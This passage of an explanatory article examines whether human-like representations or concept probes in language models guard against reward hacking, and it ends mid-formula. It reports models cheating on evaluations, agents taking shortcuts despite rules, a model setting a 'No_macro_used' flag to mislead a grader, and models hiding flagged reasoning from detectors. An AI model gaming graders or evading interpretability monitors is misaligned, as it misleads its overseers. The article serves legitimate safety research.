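# Whether matching a model's internal features to human concepts protects against reward hacking

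## What features, concepts and reward hacking are

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's training or test score without achieving what the developers meant the score to measure. It is common in current language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that researchers have no remedy that keeps working as models rapidly grow more capable.

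One proposed defence against reward hacking relies on the internal features that neural networks build as they learn. Some of these features correspond to human concepts, such as honesty, harm or cheating. Some researchers expect a model whose features closely match human concepts to be less prone to exploiting a flawed score. Others want to use the features during training, by detecting a concept in the network and rewarding or penalising it.

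### Activations and directions

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes the result on. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting list. Each layer then computes a new list for each token, using information from earlier tokens, and the last layer's numbers give a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for a given input. In a large model it has thousands of entries, and people often can't interpret a single entry on its own.

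A feature is a property of the input or output that a network encodes in its activations, often along one direction. An activation with two entries can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper, and one with four thousand entries as a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space, where a direction is still an arrow. A point can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that scores highly along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn".

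The distance of an activation along a direction (an arrow of length one) is called its projection. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and the activation (1, −1) has a projection of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the direction encodes "this text is in French", the text behind the first activation should be more French than the text behind the second. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the general condition that the projection has to rise, at least approximately, with the presence of the property.

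A stronger version, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as a formula, treats the whole activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept the network is encoding. If so, subtracting the activations of two inputs that differ in only one concept should give that concept's direction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites the standard evidence that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". Researchers also find directions by training a probe, which is a small classifier that detects a concept from activations, or a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary.

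The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether it is testable in its usual form, since such a claim is well defined only for a specific model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. This restriction matters for training because training changes the model. A direction that encoded dishonesty may no longer do so after another thousand steps, so someone has to check again.

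### Where features and human concepts part

A human concept is a category or property that people use and can recognise in examples, such as "dishonest" or "water background". Ordinary training does not force a network's features to match such concepts. A network may encode a property that people have no word for. It may also have a feature that matches a human concept on nearly every available example but tracks something else, which is harder to notice.

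*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how this can happen in bird recognition. CUB is a set of bird photographs labelled with traits such as beak shape. A concept bottleneck model first scores the traits and then names the species from those scores, so that a person can inspect and correct the reasons. But the score for "curved beak" may come from cues to the species. If the network recognises a curved-beaked species by its plumage, the score will be right even when a branch hides the beak. In the paper's first check, classifiers trained on the true trait labels alone named the species correctly only about 37% of the time. Bottleneck models do better, so either their trait scores or some path around the scores must carry information about the species that the labels lack.

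A model can also mix separate concepts together internally. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which language models entangled the morality of an output with its grammaticality. A developer who rewarded the "moral" feature of such a model would partly be rewarding good grammar.

### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant breeders' rights.

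Everything after that is post-training. Developers usually first show the model examples of instructions with good responses, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy when it is viewed as a rule for choosing outputs.

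For qualities such as helpfulness, the score comes from a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second network to their choices. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual formula. If the reward model assigns answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that people prefer A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

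If the two scores are equal, the reward model predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For mathematics and programming, they often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against a set of tests.

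Developers who use a reward model rarely let the policy chase its score freely. They maximise

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model),

where the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the model at the start of this stage. The number β sets the price of moving. The reason for the penalty, as *Alignment Tampering* (2026) explains it, is that a reward model is reliable only for the kind of answers it saw in its own training, and the penalty keeps the policy among them.

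The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Bhalla and colleagues start from this formula. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start and one scores a single point higher. With β at 1, the better-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.1, about 22,000 times as likely. A small β helps if the extra point reflects real quality, but if the point reflects a quirk of the reward model, the policy will produce the quirk almost every time.

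Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but works without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

### Proxy objectives and reward hacking

A proxy objective is a measurable score that developers use in training in place of what they want. A reward model's score is one example, and the result of a set of tests is another. Optimisation pressure is how hard training or selection pushes such a score up. A small β, a long training run, and picking the best-scoring of a thousand answers all increase it.

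For example, a school's governors may want pupils to learn, but learning is difficult to measure, so they judge the head teacher by the share of candidates who pass the final exam. The head can raise the pass rate by improving the teaching, or by persuading the weakest pupils not to sit the exam, which doesn't help anyone learn. The head has little reason to do the latter if the governors only glance at the pass rate once a year, but considerable reason if the head's job depends on it.

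ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is a harmless example of reward hacking in AI. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward intended to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, this reward tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, so mentioning a goblin was an easy way to score well. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused model outputs as training examples.

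*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs that score highly on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. Common usage also covers raising the proxy score in ways that merely fail to achieve the goal. According to the survey, reward hacking happens partly because a single score compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so very different outputs can receive the same number, and a valid proof may score no higher than a fabricated one. Early in training this does little harm, because most ways of raising the score also raise quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual outputs that were rare or absent in the evaluator's own training, and the scores of these outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. This is a form of Goodhart's law,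 which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Nearly every model in recent tests showed the behaviour. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that almost all the coding models studied tried to obtain the answer to a programming problem instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with explicit rules, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested broke them some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. It found no clear trend with capability, and its use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent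 to deceive.

Rates are much higher when every task contains a shortcut. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents three tasks in which they had to build predictors from tables of data and improve their score on a public test. In one task, the rows came from recurring sources, such as a user or a device, and an agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. This raises the public score but fails on a hidden test with new sources. Across all three tasks, 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking, and an explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the hacked runs that the researchers checked for it. This counts against the hope that the right concepts will protect a model, since an agent can describe a shortcut and still take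 it.

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

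Reinforcement learning probably contributes to reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained with more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the difference is in the expected direction.

### Two versions of the question

Good behaviour in training does not reveal which property a model has learned to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. In those levels, running right looks the same from outside as seeking the coin. This is why researchers look at internal features and ask whether matching them to human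 concepts protects against reward hacking, a question that has two versions.

One version of the question concerns the model's similarity structure as a whole, meaning which items it treats as similar and which as different. People, for example, find a wolf more like a dog than like a sledge. Representational alignment is the degree to which the model's similarity structure matches people's. The question is whether a model with high representational alignment is harder to mislead, for instance because it applies what it learns about one case to the same other cases that a person would.

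In the other version, developers use readings of particular concepts in training, and the question is whether this reduces exploitation or only changes its form. A developer might use the activations to compute a score s for a concept, such as flattery or an internal sign that an agent is about to open a forbidden file. In the form that Bhalla and colleagues give, the developer then replaces the reward r with r − λs, where λ sets the size of the penalty. A developer can also reward a high score instead of penalising it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has trained a model to make fewer false statements using probes as the source of reward.

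A model might share most of people's similarity judgements and still learn to rewrite the tests used to grade it, because judging two things to be alike doesn't determine how it acts on them. A model whose similarity judgements are very unlike people's might still have a single direction that cleanly represents "dishonest".

Training on a probe's concept score also creates a new problem, because the score becomes part of the proxy objective. Under optimisation pressure, the score may become inaccurate even while the model still represents dishonesty well. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the standing objection that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. On this view, if training penalises "bad thoughts" that a detector can see, the model learns to have them where the detector cannot see them. Goodfire runs its probes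 on a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained cannot lower its penalty by rearranging its own activations, but it can still learn to give answers that the probes score wrongly.

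## Comparing how models and people judge similarity

To measure representational alignment, researchers give the same items to a model and to people, measure how similar the items are to one another for each, and compare the two sets of similarities. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews such work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Its framework divides most studies into five parts that the researchers control: the items, the two systems, the measurements from each system, an optional step that turns the measurements into vectors, and a function that reduces the comparison to one number. Changing any of these parts can change the result.

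In one example, researchers showed a monkey and a person the same pictures and recorded activity in the same part of the visual cortex, using electrodes for the monkey and a brain scanner for the person. Researchers can't subtract one recording from the other, because an electrode has no counterpart in the scan. Neural networks have the same problem, since the twelfth entry of one network's activation doesn't correspond to the twelfth entry of another's. But if the monkey's brain responds similarly to two faces and differently to a banana, researchers can check whether the person's does too.

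### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model's similarity judgments with people's for every pair of items. Researchers first make one table for the model and one for people, each with a row and a column for every item and a similarity in each cell. If they have access to the model's activations, they can compute similarity from those, for instance as the cosine of the angle between two items' activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With people, or with a model available only as a chatbot, they have to ask for similarity ratings. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, give an example prompt with two colours, written as computer codes, and a request for a similarity between 0 and 1.

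The researchers then list each table's similarities in the same order, counting each pair once, and correlate the two lists. Three items give three pairs, and 67 items give 2,211.

Suppose the items are three actions: stealing sweets, returning a wallet and lying to a friend. People and a model give these similarities:

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing sweets / returning a wallet | 0.1 | 0.2 |
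| Stealing sweets / lying to a friend | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Returning a wallet / lying to a friend | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The model and people both rate stealing and lying as the most similar pair, and stealing and returning a wallet as the least similar. Because they order the pairs the same way, their rank correlation, which uses only that order, is 1.0. Their linear correlation, which also uses the distances between the ratings, is about 0.93, largely because the model rates returning a wallet as twice as similar to lying as people do.

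The gap between rank and linear correlation can be much wider. If the model rated returning a wallet and lying at 0.59, almost the same as stealing and lying, the rank correlation would still be 1.0 but the linear correlation would fall to about 0.65. Rank correlation makes sense if the model and people may be using the scale differently, so that 0.6 from one means the same as 0.7 from the other. But it can hide a bad mistake, as it does in this example. It is also unsuitable as a training target, because a small change in the similarities usually leaves their order, and therefore the score, unchanged.

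Three pairs are too few for a real study. They can be ranked in only six orders, so a model that answered at random would reach a rank correlation of 1.0 about one time in six.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a similar pair of tables, usually computed from activations. Each cell holds the dot product of two items' activations, the same sum of products as in a projection. Call the tables K and L. The next step is to centre them: from each cell, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. If K′ and L′ are the centred tables,

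CKA = Σ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ / (√(Σ K′ᵢⱼ²) × √(Σ L′ᵢⱼ²)),

where each sum runs over all the cells. The top of the fraction is large if the same cells are high in both tables. The bottom removes the effect of overall size, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

If each of the three actions in the example has a similarity of 1 to itself, the ratings can be used as dot products, and CKA is about 0.98. *Contravariance Theory*, a 2026 paper, compares RSA and CKA mathematically. They agree when the match is nearly perfect but can differ when it is weaker, because their last steps discard different information.

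In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) count at least 12 ways of calculating CKA. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn in their framework paper that the choice among them can have a large effect on the score.

### The odd-one-out task

People find it hard to rate the similarity of a banjo and a lion numerically, and two people may use the same scale differently. The odd-one-out task avoids these problems by having people pick which of three items is least like the other two. This also identifies the pair they find most similar. For a model, researchers can compute the cosine similarity of each pair from its activations, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining item as the model's choice. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the person's.

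Given stealing, lying and returning a wallet, people and the model both pick returning a wallet as the odd one out. This single answer tells us little, because it would be the same whether the similarity between stealing and lying was 0.7 or 0.41. Finer differences show up only across many triplets.

Most of this work uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared vision models with 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers, who picked the odd one out of three pictures. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33%, and the best possible accuracy is only about 67% because people disagree. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but there is no obvious answer for a knife, a table and a candelabra.

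### What raises the match

The 2022 study found that bigger and more accurate vision models were not more human-like. The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, made no visible difference. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, had almost no correlation with odd-one-out accuracy (0.099). Changing the training objective substantially changed how well a network matched people, but changing the architecture made little difference.

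Models trained on pictures with captions, or on very large and varied collections of labelled pictures, generally matched people better than models trained on ImageNet alone. But more data of the same kind seemed unlikely to close the remaining gap. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet these better models all scored between 60% and 61.5%, even with an adjustment fitted to human answers.

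Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, came to a different conclusion about size. They had people learn a hidden rule from examples, such as which of two cartoon dinosaurs liked metallic objects, with a new picture on every trial. They then trained simple predictors on the activations of 86 networks, using the same examples, and checked how well these predicted people's choices. Larger networks did better (a correlation of 0.48), as did networks trained on more images (0.52). The networks differed in many ways, so the correlations do not isolate the effect of size. The task was also different, because a person learning a rule can attend to one property and ignore most of what makes two objects similar.

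The largest comparison for language models is by Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 openly available models about 128 objects from THINGS, with questions such as "is a lion more similar to a banjo or a car?", and collected 35,000 answers from each model. They used the answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, with objects judged similar close together. They then compared the models with people using Procrustes analysis, which rotates, resizes and shifts one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference.

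Instruction tuning, usually the first step of post-training, was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people. Larger models also matched people better (a correlation of 0.45), but after the researchers accounted for the other properties, size explained nothing further, while layer width still did. Training on images as well as text gave no advantage and predicted a slightly worse match in the combined analysis, although the sample contained few such models.

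Models without instruction tuning may have matched people less well simply because they are bad at answering the question. The study used the models' answers, not their activations, so their internal similarities could be as human-like as those of their tuned versions. The study does show that general ability is not enough for a close match with people. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower test scores, and fastText, a far simpler system that assigns each word a fixed vector, did notably well.

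In the few model families with versions saved at several stages, training on example responses and DPO both improved the match between model and human similarity judgments. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers had a weaker effect. Because reinforcement learning probably contributes to reward hacking, it would be useful to know whether it preserves human-like similarity judgments, but there are too few saved versions to tell.

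Results for models that handle images are mixed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out answers from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a model that accepts pictures. Both models' similarity judgments strongly resembled people's, and the researchers could name many of the dimensions behind them, such as "animal-related". But using pictures does not always improve the match. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o's ratings with human similarities derived from pictures. The correlation was 0.69 when GPT-4o rated the objects' names, but only 0.55 to 0.61 when it rated pictures of them. It rose to between 0.61 and 0.65 when GPT-4o first described each picture and then compared the descriptions.

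The match is also weaker for subtler material. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) tested sentences that included sarcasm and slang. The models' ratings of the sentences agreed fairly well with people's. But under RSA, which compares the pattern of similarities between sentences, the models agreed with people substantially less, and less than people agreed with each other. A model can therefore give human-like answers about single items while relating the items to one another differently.

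### High scores without the same information

Cloos and colleagues tested the measures by optimising the scores directly. For each set of recordings from five experiments on monkeys, they filled a table of the same shape with random numbers, then used an algorithm to adjust the numbers gradually and raise their similarity to the recordings. During this process, they trained a classifier to read information about the task from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to the colour or the movement of some dots.

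For one recording, CKA came close to its maximum of 1, but the classifier still did worse on the artificial data than on the real recording. The artificial data scored as similar without carrying the same information about the task. Researchers also could not treat any one score as good enough in general, because for another recording, the score at which most of the task information became readable ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

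The explanation lies in how CKA weights different directions. Any set of activations can be split into perpendicular directions, called principal components, in order of how much of the variation each accounts for. Cloos and colleagues show that if noise replaces one component, the CKA between the original and the damaged version is roughly

(sum of the squared variances of the other components) / (sum of all the squared variances).

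Suppose one component accounts for 90% of the variation and a second for the remaining 10%. Replacing the second with noise removes all the information in it, but lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. The Procrustes score that the researchers used would fall to about 0.71.

This is a serious weakness if the aim is to prevent reward hacking. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out in their framework paper that a network may rely heavily on a feature that accounts for little of the variation in its activations. Dishonesty could easily be such a feature in a model that mostly processes recipes, emails and code. Two models could then have a CKA of 0.99 even if only one represented dishonesty.

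The opposite error is also possible. The framework paper describes a hypothetical system that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. RSA would rate them as very different, although both contain the same information. A method that predicts each neuron in one system from a weighted sum of the other's neurons would rate them as identical.

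### When measures disagree

The choice of similarity measure can also change which model looks most human-like or most brain-like. When Cloos and colleagues compared several small networks with recordings from two areas of the monkey brain, the choice of measure affected which networks came out closest and whether they did better than simple baselines.

The measures can also agree. In the comparison of 77 language models, RSA, CKA and Procrustes gave highly correlated results, so the finding about instruction tuning probably does not depend on the measure. When the measures conflict, Procrustes may be the safest of the three, because in one of the monkey recordings a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but the Procrustes score could be much lower when the CKA score was high.

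A network with a higher similarity score can be worse at predicting people's behaviour. Demircan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same images, some to match images to captions and others to recognise altered copies of the same image. The networks trained on altered copies had a higher CKA with the features behind the task, which came from human similarity judgements, but the caption-trained networks predicted people's choices better. Across all the networks in the study, a higher CKA did go with better predictions (a correlation of 0.67), but it was unreliable for choosing between these two kinds of training.

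### Whose similarities, and of what

Most studies compare a model's judgments with the average of several people's judgments. In the study by Ogg and colleagues, eight people rated the similarity of every pair among 67 words, and GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with their average. The correlation between two people's ratings was lower, with a median of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.65.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging cancels out individual differences and mistakes. The best correlation between single runs of the models and single people was 0.63. The researchers also tried to simulate a varied group by giving GPT-4o a series of identities, such as "Ms. Olson", but its answers varied far less than those of real people.

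For moral concepts, the average similarity rating may not match anyone's view. If half of a group rates the similarity between lying to a friend and stealing sweets at 0.9 and the other half rates it at 0.1, a model that answers 0.5 matches the group's average exactly but is 0.4 away from every member's rating. Someone has to decide whose ratings the model should match, and using the average makes that choice implicitly.

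How closely a model matches people depends as much on the items being compared as on the people judging them. Ogg and colleagues used two sets of pictures of the same 55 objects, one with the objects cut out on a grey background and one with natural surroundings. An older vision network's similarity judgments had a correlation with people's of 0.41 on the first set and 0.56 on the second. In the 2022 study of vision models, before any adjustment to fit human answers, networks trained on captioned pictures were among the best at matching people on animals and among the worst on vehicles.

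Similarity rankings carry over to some extent from one set of images to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how similar pairs of vision models were to each other on different sets of images. The results from one set had an average correlation of 0.76 with those from another. The results were least consistent for models trained on labelled images, so a ranking from a single set is weaker evidence for those models.

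Even a large set of items does not show which of two properties a model relies on if the two always occur together in the set. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture usually occur together. A network that relies on texture can judge similarity much as a person who relies on shape does, and the difference appears only with unusual pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Reward hacking often involves such unusual cases.

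The THINGS objects are a poor guide to reward hacking because they don't include ways of cheating on a task. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words and found broadly the same pattern, but those don't include ways of cheating either. A more relevant experiment would have models and people judge the similarity of three actions: fixing a bug, deleting the failing test, and deleting a test that is out of date. The last two look almost the same in the code, but a person who knew the circumstances would group the first and the last together.

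## Testing whether a model represents a particular concept

A similarity score can be high even when the model doesn't represent a particular concept, such as dishonesty, so researchers also look for individual concepts directly in the activations. Most of their tools turn an activation into a single number that should be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent.

### Linear probes and differences of means

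Researchers who want a probe for dishonesty start with labelled examples, perhaps 500 dishonest answers and 500 honest ones. They run the model on each answer and record its activation at one layer. A linear probe computes a score from the activation z,

score = w · z + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of z, b is a single number, and the dot stands for the same sum of products as in a projection. An algorithm adjusts w and b until the dishonest answers score high and the honest ones low. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%.

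The difference of means uses the same examples but needs no fitting:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it.

The concept score is then the projection of an activation onto this direction. Bhalla and colleagues interpret both kinds of score as estimates of the log-odds that an output expresses the concept. For example, odds of 20 to 1 are log-odds of about 3.

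The two methods can give quite different directions, even with perfect data. Suppose an activation has only two entries. Dishonesty adds 2 to the first entry, and formal language adds 3 to both.

| Answer | Activation | First entry | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, informal | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, formal | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Dishonest, informal | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Dishonest, formal | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |

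The dishonest answers average (3.5, 1.5) and the honest ones average (1.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This is exactly what dishonesty adds, but it makes a poor detector because it uses only the first entry, where the formal honest answer scores higher than the informal dishonest one. A probe with weights (1, −1) separates the two groups perfectly, because subtracting the second entry cancels out the formality. Its direction is 45 degrees away from the difference of means.

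However, the probe's direction is a poor choice for changing the concept. To make the probe classify the informal dishonest answer as honest, a developer would move the answer's activation along that direction from (2, 0) to (1, 1), which also makes the answer more formal. Moving it along the difference of means to (0, 0) changes only the dishonesty.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction because some of its training methods need the direction along which activations change with a concept. The difference of means finds that direction if the change is the same everywhere and the examples are balanced in other respects. If all the dishonest answers in the table were formal and all the honest ones informal, the difference would be (5, 3), which is mostly formality. To avoid this problem, Fel and colleagues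 looked for a "water background" direction using pictures of the same 64 birds on both land and water. In that setting, the difference of means also worked better than the probes they tried at reducing a model's reliance on the background.

Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. A model might place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two directions. A probe could still detect Monday, because Monday's activations lie furthest out on one side. But adding the same vector to each day can't turn every day into the next one, since the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. Fel and colleagues note that a curved concept like this can often be read linearly even when changing it requires a nonlinear method.

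### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences of means find only the concepts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. It is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of directions from a dictionary,

z ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where c is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero or positive. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. In a common version, training minimises

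(distance between z and the approximation)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The second term penalises every active feature, so only a few features are active for any one activation. A larger λ makes the description shorter but less accurate.

The features come without names, so researchers usually give another language model the passages on which a feature was strongest and ask what they have in common. The resulting label can be wrong, because these passages are a small and unusual sample. A feature that is strongest on confessions of fraud may also respond weakly to any mention of money, so the label "fraud" would describe only the extreme cases. One way to check a label is to see whether a model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.

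A dictionary's features may also be narrower or broader than human concepts. One dictionary might have a single feature for dishonesty, while a larger one has separate features for flattery, forged documents and white lies. A developer who penalised only the forgery feature would leave the other two unpenalised. A single feature might also respond to both cover-ups and apologies because they often appear together. Some concepts may have no feature at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the gaps in a dictionary are unpredictable, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

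Some researchers doubt that the second network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons, the units that each compute one number, are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. Without labelled examples, the neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe is therefore still the stronger option for a concept that people can already label.

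### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

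(distance between z and R(V(z)))².

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to close reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the true activations.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in this form. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this training, the reconstructions usually accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, which rose to 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

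This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carried information. The researchers tested for such a code by shuffling bullet points, paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

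False statements are a bigger problem. They made up a substantial share of the descriptions, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. Most were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements were more often true when they were about the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check these statements against the text, but they have no equivalent way to check statements about the model's plans or beliefs.

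The tool has already identified a possible case of reward hacking. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The model's written output did not discuss a grader, but the tool's descriptions of its activations did, and they presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader. These descriptions are often wrong, so they justify further investigation but don't establish the model's intent.

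### Accuracy, calibration and specificity

High accuracy on the examples used to fit a probe is almost no evidence that the model represents the concept. A probe with 4,000 weights can usually separate 1,000 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Researchers therefore test the probe on examples they held back. A harder test uses a different kind of text, such as sales emails for a probe fitted to answers about geography. This test is more relevant to reward hacking, which often involves unusual outputs.

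The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it, counting ties as half. The four answers in the table form four pairs of one dishonest and one honest answer. The difference of means ranks three of the pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75, and the probe ranks all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0.3 means that examples without the concept tend to score higher than examples with it.

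A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.96 might catch 90% of cheating and wrongly flag 10% of honest work. If 100 of 10,000 outputs involve cheating, the probe will flag 90 of those and 990 honest outputs, so only one alarm in twelve will be correct. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If training raised every score by 5, the AUROC would not change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold might go off constantly.

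A probe must also be well calibrated, meaning that among the cases it gives a 70% probability, about 70% have the concept. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, selected their probes mainly by AUROC, then checked calibration and looked through the predictions on sample text for inconsistencies. Calibration matters when developers use a probe as a reward because the policy then responds to the size of the score, not just the ranking. An overconfident probe would over-reward small improvements.

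A good reading should also be specific to the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They expected few such signs in ordinary coding sessions, and the method flagged only 2 of 50. Both were conversations about designing tests for AI models, so the method had probably detected the topic rather than the belief. A detector for cheating could similarly flag a code review that warns against cheating, and a penalty based on that detector would discourage the warning.

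### Encoded and used

A probe can show that a model's activations encode a concept, but not that the model uses the concept to make decisions. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may encode an applicant's gender because the CV mentions it, and this is harmless if the decision would be the same for an otherwise identical applicant of another gender.

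Reliance is how far a model's decision would change if the concept changed. If s(z) is the number on which the decision depends, such as the screening score, researchers can measure reliance as

s(z) − s(z′),

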